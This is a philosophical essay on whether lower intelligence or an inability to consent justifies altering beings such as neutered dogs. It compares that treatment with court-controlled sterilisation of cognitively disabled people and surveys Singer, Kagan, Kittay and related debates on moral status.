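# Moral Status, Intelligence and the Alteration of Beings That Cannot Consent

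## What are moral status, consent and modification?

Humans alter the bodies of many beings that cannot consent, and the rules differ greatly depending on whose body it is. Neutering dogs and cats is the most common operation British vets perform, and the decision is the owner's. Wongsaengchan and McKeegan (2019) surveyed 451 people for *The Views of the UK Public Towards Routine Neutering of Dogs and Cats*, and more than 80% supported doing it routinely. But under the Court of Protection's *Applications Relating to Medical Treatment* (2022), doctors in England and Wales who want to sterilise a person who cannot consent should in most, if not all, cases go to a judge first, even if the family and every doctor agree. Rocha (2026), in *Forced sterilisation of women and girls with disabilities in Portugal*, counts twelve countries that still allow the operation without the person's consent,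 and campaigns to make it a crime across the European Union.

People who defend treating dogs differently from humans tend to say that dogs are less intelligent and so matter less, or that a dog cannot decide for itself and somebody has to. Owners often mean both, but these are separate arguments that would justify quite different things. Explaining them properly requires a few terms from moral philosophy, most of which people use imprecisely in ordinary speech.

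### Standing, status and agency

A being has moral standing if it matters morally, to any degree, for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal has moral standing if there is at least some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on others. A fingernail has no moral standing, so nobody needs a reason to cut one off and throw it away. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might make them cruel to other people. That is a reason to treat a dog well, but it doesn't give the dog moral standing because it concerns only harm to humans.

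Moral status is how much, or in what way, a being with moral standing counts. Many philosophers use one term for both ideas, which makes it easy to mistake "a dog counts for less" for "a dog does not count". Philosophers also disagree about what it means to count. For utilitarians, who judge an act by the total welfare it produces, it means only that the being's pleasures and pains are included in the total. On their view, neutering a dog is right if it does more good than harm overall, counting everyone it affects, including the dog. Other philosophers hold that some beings have claims that greater total welfare does not ordinarily override. On this view, a being with full moral status is so strongly protected against killing, experiment and other interference that nobody may normally kill one such being to save several others.

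Different treatment is weak evidence of different moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that it may be worse for a parent to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same status. Similarly, a woman may have a stronger claim than a dog against sterilisation simply because she has more to lose. She may want children, and she may understand the loss for the rest of her life. Someone could accept different rules for dogs and people for that reason without assigning dogs a lower moral status.

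A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard ties moral agency to the ability to evaluate one's own motives and change one's conduct accordingly. She observes that people who think humans are superior to animals usually appeal to this moral nature, but she argues that the claim of superiority makes no sense. Johnson (2021) treats who has moral status and who has moral responsibility as separate questions. Babies show the difference most clearly, because we don't blame them for biting but can still wrong them by hurting them.

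### Feeling and thinking

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Cognitive complexity is the richness of a being's mental capacities, such as planning, self-awareness, language and reasoning. It is roughly what people mean when they call one animal more intelligent than another.

A being can feel a great deal even if it reasons rather little. In the English case *Re. DE*, the judge, King (2013), described a 36-year-old man with a lifelong learning disability. A quick test put his IQ at 40, which corresponds to a mental age between six and nine. He could not live alone or use money. He also loved football, swam with a club, and had kept up a loving relationship with his girlfriend for more than ten years. When she broke it off for some months, he was very upset, and there is no reason to think that his low IQ made his distress any smaller. The gap between feeling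 and reasoning may be wider still in some animals. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper (2025) think that most familiar pets, including koi carp and geckos, have preferences and act to satisfy them, but they allow that some creatures in human homes may be sentient and yet unable to direct their own behaviour.

Anyone who claims that a dog matters less because it is less intelligent must explain why reasoning ability should affect how much its pain counts. Evidence about its intelligence is not enough. A dog with a burnt paw suffers because it is sentient, and its inability to do algebra does not lessen the pain.

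### What valid consent requires

A person who consents permits someone else to do a particular thing to her, under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles in a cancer examination has agreed only to that examination. Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, but only if it meets four conditions.

To give valid consent, a person must understand what she is agreeing to. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats this as a separate requirement, which even a competent adult who agrees freely can fail to meet. Her agreement must also be voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that if a patient offers a kidney only because her family coerces her, surgeons have good reason not to rely on her word. The person must also be competent, meaning able to make the decision in question.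 Finally, she must communicate her decision, because a private wish gives nobody permission. She can do this with a signature or, by convention, by holding still while a nurse approaches with a syringe.

In English law, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets a test of competence that applies to one decision at a time. A person cannot make a decision for himself if he is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision by any means. In DE's case, after he had 14 one-hour sessions with a psychologist and a specialist nurse, everyone involved accepted that he could consent to sexual relations, but that he could not decide about contraception and would never be able to. Competence is therefore a poor basis for ranking whole beings, because it can vary between decisions in the same person and some of it can be gained through teaching.

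Pepper and Healey argue in *Interspecies Justice* that dogs are competent in this piecemeal way too. A dog knows what it needs to know to choose between the couch and a walk. They argue that it still cannot consent to the walk, because consenting means intentionally waiving a right. To do that, a being must know that it has rights, know that it can waive them, and mean to give permission. The philosopher Mark Rowlands disagrees, and would count a dog's excitement at the question "Do you want to go for a walk?" as consent. Pepper and Healey reply that wanting something is not enough even among humans. A patient may badly want an operation but refuse it for religious reasons, and the surgeon must then not operate. That seems right, and it means that animals could not consent even if they were well informed about the choice.

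Animals cannot give informed consent, but they can agree or refuse in other ways, called assent and dissent. On Pepper and Healey's account, a dog assents to a car ride when it knows what the ride involves and gets in. It dissents by struggling, hiding or refusing to move. Assent need not be joyful (a dog may put up with a bath), but the evidence for it must be stronger when more is at stake. Indifference may be enough for stroking an animal but not for riding it or setting it to work. They hold that a human who overrides an animal's dissent violates its rights if the animal is competent to make the choice.

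A dog cannot assent to being neutered, because it has no idea what castration is. A dog that walks happily into the clinic has agreed only to the trip. If it fights the needle, its resistance may still carry some weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a human patient's "No" to an intervention in the body often counts even when the patient lacks the capacity to authorise a "Yes". Doctors who treat unconscious people sometimes appeal instead to the consent a patient would have given if able. This is much harder to apply to a dog, because a dog that could understand surgery would be a very different animal and would want different things.

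### Three kinds of intervention

"Modification" covers several things that raise different problems. A vet who neuters a dog, docks its tail or removes a cat's claws alters an existing individual. The animal already has a body and preferences, and can end up better or worse off than it was. Some philosophers claim that animals have a right to bodily integrity. *Unwanted Desires*, a conference paper on neutering, describes this right as attached to the features an animal was born with.

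Breeders and genetic engineers alter a lineage before the affected animals exist, when there is no one to consent or refuse. The resulting animal never had an unaltered body to lose, so it is harder to argue that the change took something from it. Its welfare is still a moral question, because it may suffer from the features they chose for it.

Owners and farmers also control animals' behaviour and movement, often without touching their bodies. Healey and Pepper point to cages, harnesses, leads and muzzles. They also include training, because socialising an animal into human habits shapes its character and the kind of life it can lead. Control is usually easier to undo than surgery, since an owner can unclip a lead but cannot reverse a castration. But control continues every day, and long training may change what an animal wants as surely as an operation would.

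One act can belong to all three kinds. Castration removes organs from a living dog. It also ends the dog's line, and Wongsaengchan and McKeegan's respondents put preventing genetic disease or unwanted traits in the next generation among their three strongest reasons for neutering dogs. Owners also hope it will stop a male from escaping, mounting and marking with urine. A justification for one of these effects may not justify the others. The essay *the moral convenience of loving dogs* gives the example of vasectomy, which prevents litters but leaves a dog's hormones working. An owner who cares only about preventing litters would need another reason to prefer castration.

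### The two arguments

The argument from lower status, applied to neutering, runs as follows.

1. Beings with less cognitive complexity have lower moral status.
2. Dogs have less cognitive complexity than humans.
3. So dogs have lower moral status than humans.
4. Humans may alter a being of lower moral status without its consent if this benefits others enough.
5. So humans may neuter dogs without their consent if this benefits others enough.

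The argument from incapacity starts somewhere else.

1. A dog cannot give or withhold valid consent to surgery.
2. Where a being cannot decide a matter for itself, a guardian may decide for it, provided the decision serves that being's own good.
3. Neutering serves this dog's own good.
4. So this dog's guardian may choose neutering for it.

Suppose that neutering a particular dog would harm it slightly and save its owner a great deal of trouble. Someone who accepts the argument from lower status can approve, because the benefit to the owner counts in favour of the operation, but someone who relies on the dog's incapacity cannot. The argument from lower status also doesn't depend on the dog being unable to decide. It would apply equally to an animal that fully understood the operation and refused it.

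The argument from incapacity does not depend on ranking beings by moral status. On the usual view, a seven-year-old girl has full moral status, yet adults may treat her paternalistically, overriding some of her choices for her own good. Her parents may agree to have her appendix removed but may not sell her kidney. Healey and Pepper likewise say that others may sometimes decide for people with dementia, within limits, but that this does not entitle anyone to use them. English judges apply a similar rule, under which relatives' interests count only so far as they affect the patient's own.

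In practice, people mix the two arguments. Preventing disease, a leading reason in the British survey, is mostly for the animal's sake. Preventing unwanted behaviour, another leading reason for neutering cats, is largely for the owner's, though a cat that stops fighting also gets hurt less. *The moral convenience of loving dogs* stresses that the person who decides is often the person who benefits. Someone can easily start with the dog's health and switch to the nuisance it causes when the health case looks weak. They are then making a different argument and have to defend the claim about status.

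A critic of that claim can reject premise 1 by holding that equal pains count equally whoever feels them, or that intelligence stops mattering above some minimum. The premise also seems to imply, awkwardly, that infants and people like DE rank below other humans. A critic can separately reject premise 4. Even if a dog counts for less than a person, it may count for enough that a tidier house is no reason to operate on it, or it may have a right not to be altered despite its lower status.

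The most ordinary dispute about the argument from incapacity is over premise 3, and vets themselves are divided. *Inconvenient Desires* (Palmer, Corr and Sandøe 2012) contrasts the American Veterinary Medical Association, which promotes routine neutering of cats and dogs that will not breed, with European associations that prefer to judge case by case when reproduction is not an issue. Premise 2 is the deeper problem. As it stands, it gives no weight to dissent and assumes that the guardian is entitled to be in charge. Healey and Pepper dispute this with a story about Anna, who pushes a child into a pond because she craves the power of directing the rescue. The bystanders have to follow her orders, since only she knows how to save the child, but her power over them is still illegitimate because she created the emergency. Healey and Pepper think humans are in a similar position when they continue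 the practice of keeping pets and then cite the animals' dependence to justify ruling them. If they are right, an owner may still have to make decisions for an existing dog, but its helplessness does not justify breeding another.

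## Does a more intelligent being count for more?

The argument from lower status depends on the claim that beings with less cognitive complexity have lower moral status. Philosophers who accept some version of this claim believe in a hierarchy in which a person's interests or rights count for more than a dog's because the person has a higher status. Unitarians reject the hierarchy and hold that equal interests count equally, whoever has them, so a dog's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a person. Both groups agree that dogs have moral standing.

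### Singer's equal consideration of interests

The best-known unitarian is the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. His *All Animals Are Equal*, the opening chapter of *Animal Liberation*, starts with equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength and kindness, so the demand for equality cannot rest on their being alike. Singer treats equality as a rule about how to act, which is to give equal weight to the like interests of everyone an action affects. He quotes a letter in which Thomas Jefferson said that black people's degree of talent "is no measure of their rights", since Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons. Singer argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it does not entitle humans to use animals either. He uses the word "speciesism", by analogy with racism, for giving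 a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

The comparison with Newton doesn't settle the matter. On a threshold view, all beings above a certain level of capacity have the same full status. Someone who holds this view can agree that Newton counts for no more than his dullest neighbour, since both are above the threshold, and still rank dogs lower because dogs are below it. But the threshold itself then needs a defence.

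Equal consideration allows different treatment because beings have different interests. In Singer's example, concern for American children requires teaching them to read, while concern for pigs may require only the company of other pigs, enough food and room to run. The principle also does not require exact comparisons of suffering between species. Singer argues that even if people stopped hurting animals only where the human interests at stake were clearly much smaller than the animals', they would still have to change their diet, their farming and much of their research.

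Singer can also say that killing a person is usually worse than killing an animal. In *Taking Life* (2011), an extract from his *Practical Ethics*, he distinguishes beings that see themselves as existing over time from beings that are conscious only of the present. A self-aware being can want to finish a degree, have children or simply go on living. Killing it thwarts those wants, and creating another happy being does not make up for that. An animal conscious only of the present has no such wants. Singer thinks that if it were painlessly killed in its sleep and replaced by another, this would be no different from its own point of view than falling asleep and waking up. He concludes that such animals are replaceable in a way that people are not, though their pains and pleasures still count in full.

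The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a utilitarian who lets other preferences outweigh the desire to live should also let newly created preferences outweigh it. Singer replies that satisfying a new preference only removes a lack that its creator caused, just as making a man thirsty and then giving him water does him no favour. He admits that this has the awful implication that it would be better if nobody had been born, because every life leaves some wishes unmet. To avoid that, he suggests that some kinds of life have a value that does not depend on anyone's preferences, but he concedes that he has no clear way to weigh the two kinds of value against each other.

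Another worry is that many animals may not live only in the present. A comment published beneath Singer's extract gives the example of a cow walking towards greener grass. If someone kills her on the way, even painlessly, she doesn't get what she was after, so she had some interest in staying alive whether or not she has any idea of death. This seems right, and it suggests that the badness of death varies by degree, with no sharp line between persons and cows. Singer's main point still holds, because greater intelligence can give a being more to lose. A unitarian can accept this without giving less weight to what the cow loses. Unitarians and defenders of hierarchy disagree about whether losses of the same size count equally.

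### Kagan's argument for hierarchy

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, thinks that even equal losses can count differently. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, summarises the case he makes in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less*. The argument has this shape:

1. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and some beings have more of them than others.
2. Unless something special prevents it, a being with more of those features counts for more.
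3. People have more of them than animals do, and some animals have more than others.
4. So, unless something special prevents it, people count for more than animals, and some animals count for more than others.

One way to define "counts for more" is to multiply a being's well-being by a number that represents its status. Suppose a person and a dog each suffer a pain of 10 units, equal in intensity and duration. The weights below are invented for illustration.

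| | Person's pain | Dog's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status (weights 1 and 1) | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Hierarchy (weights 1 and 0.4) | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 |

If there is one dose of painkiller, the unitarian has no reason to prefer either patient and might toss a coin. The believer in hierarchy gives it to the person. Even on the hierarchical view, the dog's pain would take priority if it rose above 25 units, and three dogs with 10 units each would together outweigh the person, since their combined pain is 12 units after weighting.

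Whether it is right to neuter a dog can also depend on how much weight the dog's interests get. Suppose the operation harms the dog by 10 units and saves its owner 5 units of trouble. If only the total matters, the operation is wrong when the dog's interests count as much as the owner's, but right when they get a weight of 0.4, because the dog's loss then counts as 4. If the operation saves the owner only 3 units, it is wrong at either weight. Someone who defends it by saying "it's only a dog" therefore needs to say how much less a dog counts, and Kagan does not offer a figure.

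It is easy to accept that at least some of the relevant features come in degrees. Kagan compares the minimal agency of a fly with the rich mental life of a person. Whether more of a feature brings more status is harder to judge, because Kagan presents this as what we should expect by default, but the idea has some plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Richard Arneson compares an ordinary adult, who sets many goals, with a being that sets just a few in its whole life, after weighing two or three simple options. If setting goals is what makes a being matter, it seems odd that doing vastly more of it should make no difference.

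Yet many features qualify people for something without giving more of it to those who have more of the feature. Citizens can vote once they are old enough, but a sixty-year-old does not get three times as many votes as a twenty-year-old. Kagan could answer that elections have a special reason to keep the rules simple. A unitarian can also give a reason for treating sentience as a threshold. Sentience matters because it allows things to go well or badly for a being. On this account, the size of each good or harm already reflects how well or badly things go, so a status weight has nothing left to measure.

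### Mice, castaways and biased intuitions

Kagan uses cases to argue for hierarchy. Nearly everyone would save a drowning person before a drowning mouse. Unitarians explain this by saying that the person would lose a longer and fuller life. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, presents Kagan as arguing that such a standing preference for beings with richer minds already amounts to hierarchy. The unitarian's preference does not, because it disappears whenever the mouse has as much to lose. Sebo (2021), in *How to Count Animals, more or less, by Shelly Kagan*, a review in *Mind*, reads Kagan as conceding in the same chapter that cases with unequal stakes cannot decide the issue.

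Kagan also imagines a castaway who must kill fish to stay alive. We would not let him kill an innocent person to survive, so if fish had the same right to life as people, he would have to starve. This conclusion is awkward for a unitarian who believes in strong rights, but not for Singer, who can say that the man loses far more by dying than a fish does.

In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) considers Kagan's argument about fairness his strongest. Most animals, even those whose lives go well for their kind, have much less well-being than most humans. Many philosophers believe that we should reduce inequality or give priority to those who are worst off. If mice count equally, these principles seem to require humans to spend most of their resources on creatures like mice. Kagan finds this absurd and attributes the absurdity to unitarianism.

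Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, reply that giving priority to the worst off still takes into account how much each individual gains. Ten dollars might buy a malaria net for a person or a fancy cheese for a mouse. The net may do so much more good that buying it is better, even though the mouse is worse off. They add that nobody knows how to make a mouse's life much better, and the cheese might even disturb its habitat. They are also surprised that Kagan objects to a view for demanding too much, since he defended a very demanding morality against that complaint in his first book, *The Limits of Morality*.

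Kagan could reply that the problem was never only how much we would have to give up to help animals. It may seem wrong that a contented mouse should have any claim in fairness against a better-off human, even if we can't help the mouse. But Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, argues that with some changes the same reasoning undermines Kagan's own view, and that unitarians can make any reply Kagan can. If so, worries about distribution give no reason to prefer a hierarchical view.

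In all these cases, humans judge what seems acceptable, and they benefit from the answer. Ouyang compares Kagan's readers to Chinese emperors, who would have thought it ridiculous to give most of their wealth to ordinary people. Power tends to make people confuse what suits them with what is right. Ouyang argues that the bias may be worse towards animals, because they cannot petition, strike or blame anyone. Sebo similarly argues that people underestimate what animals can feel and do, favour their own species, and know that taking animals seriously would mean changing almost everything about how humans live. He thinks simply rounding up the animals' weights would not fix this, because the same biases would affect how far people rounded.

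Elmore defends Kagan by arguing that widespread bias does not prove that a careful philosopher has failed to overcome it, and by pointing out that Kagan is a fierce critic of how humans treat animals. Animal ethicists may also be biased, in favour of equality. The two sides make claims of different strength, so I would not settle on a view halfway between them, though a cautious reader might.

The evidence of bias is a good reason to distrust a steep discount for animals, but it does not show that Sebo is right to believe the discount should be zero.

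Sebo would rely more on general principles, especially equal consideration, but Kagan disputes that principle too. According to Jaquet's reconstruction of the challenge in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Singer's principle can be read in two ways, and each is a problem for him. If it means giving equal weight to interests of equal size, it faces counterexamples. If it means giving equal weight to interests that are alike in every morally relevant way, a believer in hierarchy can accept it and reply that whose interest it is may be morally relevant. Singer then cannot use the principle against hierarchy without assuming what he wants to prove. He keeps the first reading and responds to the counterexamples. That seems the better choice, since the second reading would forbid almost nothing.

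### Normal variation and practical realism

If more capacity brings more moral status, ordinary adults should differ in status too, because some have better memories, plan further ahead or understand more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if intelligence were the basis of full moral status and status rose with it, more intelligent people would have a stronger right not to be killed. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. It is separate from the question of how a hierarchy should rank people with severe cognitive disabilities, and harder to set aside because it affects everyone.

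Kagan first answers that the differences between adults are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. This mostly satisfies him, but it won't satisfy many people, because they think adults are equals, not merely close enough to be treated as equals.

He offers them "practical realism", the idea that correct moral rules must suit the limited knowledge and motivation of the people who follow them. For example, harming an innocent person might occasionally do more good than harm, but people who judged this case by case would often get it wrong, so a simple prohibition works better. Kagan thinks the same goes for status. People could imagine a hundred levels, but they would constantly put animals on the wrong one. The best rules would have perhaps half a dozen levels, so status would rise in steps as capacities increase, and all ordinary adults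 would be on the same level.

He calls the result a limited hierarchy, and suggests these groups purely as an illustration:

- persons
- the animals closest to being persons, such as great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
- highly intelligent animals, such as dogs, pigs and parrots
- "midlevel" animals, such as rabbits, cows and squirrels
- "lower" animals, such as fish, reptiles and most birds
- insects and spiders

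Kagan says he knows too little about animals' capacities to draw the real lines. People would normally go by species, since they can't test every animal they meet, but they would make exceptions in obvious cases. If a golden retriever took a miraculous vitamin and began writing poetry and discussing its plans for next summer, it would deserve the status of a person.

Even this rough list raises doubts about present practice, because it puts pigs on the same level as dogs. Kagan insists that hierarchy does not excuse how humans treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". He admits that his book does not prove this, because a proof would need a finished theory of status. According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, he expects that theory to require vegetarianism and an end to hunting for pleasure. Greater numbers can offset lower status, which supports his view.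 If a hen's pain counts for only a tenth as much as a person's, a thousand hens with 10 units of pain each still matter as much as a hundred people with 10 units each. Sebo likewise argues that any reasonable hierarchy would often put animals first, given how many of them suffer and how much of that suffering humans cause.

Ouyang doubts that practical realism rescues equality among adults, and imagines an alien that can distinguish 100,000 levels of moral status. A doctor can save either Peter, whose remaining life is worth 1 unit, or Luka, whose remaining life is worth 1.05. Humans give both men a status of 1, so the doctor should save Luka. The alien detects that Peter is slightly more capable and gives him a status of 1.1. This raises the worth of his life to 1.1, above Luka's 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. Practical realism seems to make both verdicts true. Humans might one day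 learn to make the same distinctions as the alien, and then the inequality would return.

Kagan could accept that different rules are right for different kinds of agent, as a believer in rule-based ethics might. But then Peter and Luka would be equals only because humans are bad at telling them apart, and most people who believe in human equality do not think a better test could refute it.

The edges of the levels are also a problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that wherever we draw a line, some being just below it will differ too little from one just above it to justify a large drop in status. Calling the line vague does not help, because the blurred zone has edges of its own. The paper concludes that crossing a line should make only a moderate difference, and that any large gap in status must come from how much two beings differ. But if the size of the difference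 matters that much, it is hard to explain why it stops mattering among persons. The paper therefore finds no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above animals. Kagan can defend his lines as practical conveniences, like a voting age of 18. That is a fair defence of having lines somewhere, but a weak reason to count one animal's pain half as much as that of an animal only slightly different from it.

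Practical realism might even favour the unitarians. Kagan concedes that if people were bad enough at judging moral status, the best rule would give the same status to every being with moral standing. He thinks people are better judges than that, since anyone can tell a person from a fish. But he also says that people left to judge for themselves would routinely rank animals far too low. A rule that lets them rank animals may therefore do more harm than one that forbids it. Elmore replies, drawing on Kagan's closing remarks, that people will ignore a morality that puts mice on a level with their children but might listen to one that doesn't. Nobody on either side has tested which rule would lead people to treat animals better.

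### Why should intelligence be what scales?

Kagan argues that a being's moral status rises with the features that give it moral standing. On his view, these are sentience and agency, and he understands agency broadly as having preferences and acting on them. Intelligence raises status only indirectly, because more intelligent beings can usually form more complicated preferences and pursue them in more complicated ways.

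If sentience alone gave beings their standing, the argument would rank them by how much they can feel, not by how well they reason. Kagan therefore needs agency to matter in its own right, and he uses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that it does. He thinks that even if HAL feels nothing, it has goals, and switching it off forever would wrong it.

Brouwer and van der Deijl think this gives moral standing to far too many things. If a desire is only a disposition to act on information to bring about some result, a thermostat has desires, and so does moss that grows away from the sun. Kagan told them that real beliefs and desires require more complex representation than a thermostat has. They doubt that anyone can draw a morally relevant line between levels of complexity, and suspect that agency matters only when wanting things feels like something. Kagan could give up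 the claim that HAL has moral standing and still say that among beings that feel, those with more agency count for more. He would then have to explain why, since agency would no longer be what gives them standing.

Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to inflict a fixed amount of pain on either a human or an animal. Whoever receives the pain will forget it immediately, so it won't disrupt their plans or leave them with any dread. They ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. Kagan reports that he is inclined to help the person when a person and an animal have the same amount at stake. Many people will share that inclination, but it doesn't explain why the person should count for more, and loyalty to one's own species would also produce it.

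Agency more plausibly gives a being particular claims. A being that makes long-term plans has an interest in carrying them out, and one that understands its options has an interest in choosing between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position held by the philosopher David DeGrazia, who accepts equal consideration but says that beings with more complex interests may have extra rights, and in that sense a higher status. On such a view, sterilising a woman against her will can wrong her in ways that neutering a dog cannot wrong the dog, even though the pain of the surgery counts the same for both.

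## Which humans would an intelligence standard demote?

An intelligence standard would rank humans as well as animals. Ordinary adults differ only slightly in how well they reason, but infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities reason far less well. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal* (Arneson, 1999) quotes Jeremy Bentham's remark that an adult dog or horse reasons far better than a month-old baby and is better company.

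Philosophers call the resulting problem the argument from marginal cases. Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, introduce it with things that most people think they may do to animals but not to humans, such as owning them, neutering them and sometimes eating them. People usually defend the difference by saying that humans are rational. The argument tests that defence:

1. Suppose that a being's moral status depends only on its own cognitive complexity.
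2. Some humans, including infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities, have no more cognitive complexity than some animals.
3. Then those humans have no higher moral status than those animals.
4. So whatever an animal's low status permits others to do to it, the same low status permits them to do to those humans.

If a dog's low status lets its owner neuter it for convenience, the same reasoning would let carers sterilise a woman with similar capacities for their own convenience. Hardly anyone accepts this. Singer concludes that people should treat animals better, and nobody in the debate wants to treat disabled people like livestock. But a few philosophers do accept something close to step 3. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock (1978) discusses Kevin Donaghy, who was willing to say that killing a normally intelligent human is far worse than killing one with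 less intellect than an adult pig. She replies that he avoided the harder question of whether killing that person would be less serious than killing the pig.

Unitarians who base moral standing on sentience largely avoid demoting any humans, since a person who cannot reason can still suffer. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, defends unitarianism partly for this reason, but he admits two drawbacks. Infants born without a cerebrum cannot be conscious, so on this view they have no moral standing. And a unitarian may have to help an ordinary person before a severely disabled one when the ordinary person has more to lose. Lloyd finds the second much easier to accept than the claim that a disabled person's interests matter less even when they are just as strong.

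### Kittay's objection to the comparison

Many disability scholars object to how the argument is framed, even before considering its conclusion. The word "marginal" puts disabled people at the edge of humanity, and the argument compares them with animals. In a 2018 essay on the history of such comparisons, Crary describes how people in Europe and the English-speaking world used them to urge the abuse and killing of disabled people.

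The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, also thinks the comparison gets disabled people wrong. According to the Blog of the APA's *Eastern APA 2017 Whence Moral Personhood* (2017), which reports her address to the American Philosophical Association, Kittay thinks people with such disabilities understand more than they can show. Her daughter, for example, has made it clear that she wants others to see her as a woman.

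The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a dispute over whether any human lacks the capacities in question altogether. Kittay sees no reason to assume so. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who bases status on individual psychology, replies that the brain develops gradually before and after birth, so some people's development has very likely stopped before they became self-conscious or able to reason about what to do. The entry calls this "radical cognitive disability" and defines the category by stipulation, because even careful tests can miss understanding in someone who does not speak. Few philosophers, it adds, doubt the full moral status of people with mild or moderate disabilities. DE, who kept up a relationship for ten years and could learn to consent to sex, falls well outside the group McMahan describes.

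Kittay's point is a strong reason never to infer from someone's silence that nothing is going on in her mind. But it does not refute the argument, which depends only on such a person being possible. A theory that would give her the moral status of a dog is mistaken even if nobody can identify her with certainty.

### Potential

A baby will usually grow into an adult who can reason, while a puppy will not. Kagan holds that this potential raises the baby's moral status. As Ouyang explains, Kagan thinks potential can only add to the status of a being that already feels or wants something, so an embryo that does neither gains no status from its potential.

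Potential may not deserve much weight. A medical student is a potential surgeon, but she is not yet allowed to operate. Arneson goes further and considers abilities that a being already has but will never use. He imagines a mouse that has human-level rational abilities lying idle on one side of its brain and a fixed disposition to want only what mice want. He doubts that the idle abilities would give the mouse the moral status of a human.

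The more serious problem is that an appeal to potential doesn't protect those who lack it, such as a person with a permanent, severe cognitive disability or a baby with an illness that will kill her within the year. Philosophers keep returning to lifelong disability, despite the offence it causes, because if they discussed only infants, a defender of the intelligence standard could reply that infants have potential.

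### The norm for the species

Carl Cohen, who defended medical experiments on animals in the 1980s, argued that humans should not be tested one at a time for the capacity for moral judgement, because humans are the kind of being that makes moral judgements, and someone who cannot do so is still of that kind. T. M. Scanlon likewise thinks that we can wrong any being of a kind that can normally assess reasons, even if that being cannot. The idea is much older than either of them, and Singer (2016), in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, notes that it is common in natural law ethics, which derives morality from the nature of things. He does not count it as speciesism, since it would protect any species whose typical adults are persons.

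The species-norm view covers both infants and disabled people. But it makes a person's status depend on the abilities of other members of her species, and it is hard to see why those should matter more than her own. In Lloyd's thought experiment, someone uses gene editing to split humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who differ only in whom they can have fertile children with. By coincidence, every A-human in the next generation has a severe and heritable cognitive disability, and so do a few B-humans. On the species-norm view, a disabled A-human ranks below a B-human with exactly the same disability, because the B-human belongs to a more intelligent species.

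Cohen might answer that the norm for A-humans is still what it was before the mutations. That could work for one generation, but after twenty it would be hard to say what makes reasoning normal for a species in which nobody reasons.

### People who could have been otherwise

Kagan proposes considering what an individual could have been. Suppose that Tom suffered brain damage in a car crash ten years ago and would otherwise be an ordinary adult today. Kagan calls someone like Tom, who is not a person but could have been one, a modal person, and thinks this raises his moral status. In a 2016 article, Kagan argues that most people who think they favour their own species really hold this view, though he is not confident that anyone can defend it adequately. Steinbock had noticed the feeling behind it in 1978. When we consider a severely disabled person, she wrote, we think "That could be me",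 but it makes no sense to think that one might have been born a monkey.

Modal personhood comes in degrees. A small change to the past would have made Tom a person, whereas a dog could have been a person only in a world very unlike ours. Lloyd's A-humans have a high degree of it, since they would have been persons without their improbable mutations. The case for people with genetic disabilities is less secure, because to include them Kagan has to say that the same individual could have existed with a different genome. Some philosophers deny this, and according to Lloyd, Kagan is inclined to disagree with them but does not explain why.

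Even if Kagan is right about genomes, he needs a reason why an unrealised possibility should affect anyone's status now. Lloyd thinks the best candidate is luck, since it seems unfair that an accident could take away someone's moral status. But if one poor child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before her birth, and another's family has been poor for generations, nobody thinks the first child has a stronger claim to help, though she came much closer to being rich. Kagan also treats good and bad luck differently. If a genetic fluke gave a dog a human mind, he would give it the status to match, but he won't let bad luck lower status very far.

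In Lloyd's most troubling example, a treatment makes puppies more intelligent, but a dog called Rover misses it because of a mix-up at the vet's. If the treatment is rare, Rover could hardly have been cleverer. If nearly every puppy gets it, he easily could have been, so his status is higher. Rover himself is the same in both cases, and the only difference is what vets do to other dogs.

### Being human

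The remaining reply is that being human matters in itself. Setiya (2019) argues in *Humanism* that we have a reason to care about human beings that does not apply to other animals, and that humans have rights against us that other animals lack. On this view, a radically disabled woman has the same worth as anyone else because she is fully human. *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* offers some support from ordinary life, where we normally recognise someone as a person before we look for self-consciousness or the other capacities on philosophers' lists.

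In *The Moral Significance of Being Human*, Kittay emphasizes relationships and resists the demand for a valuable property in each individual that would justify the importance we give to humans. She compares belonging to the human species with belonging to a family, where a mother does not love her daughter as a reward for reasoning well, and rejects the comparison with race or aggressive nationalism. *Profound Intellectual Disability and the Bestowment View of Moral Status* takes a middle course, arguing that most people with profound disabilities are themselves persons, and that the rest deserve equal consideration because they have a special relation to persons.

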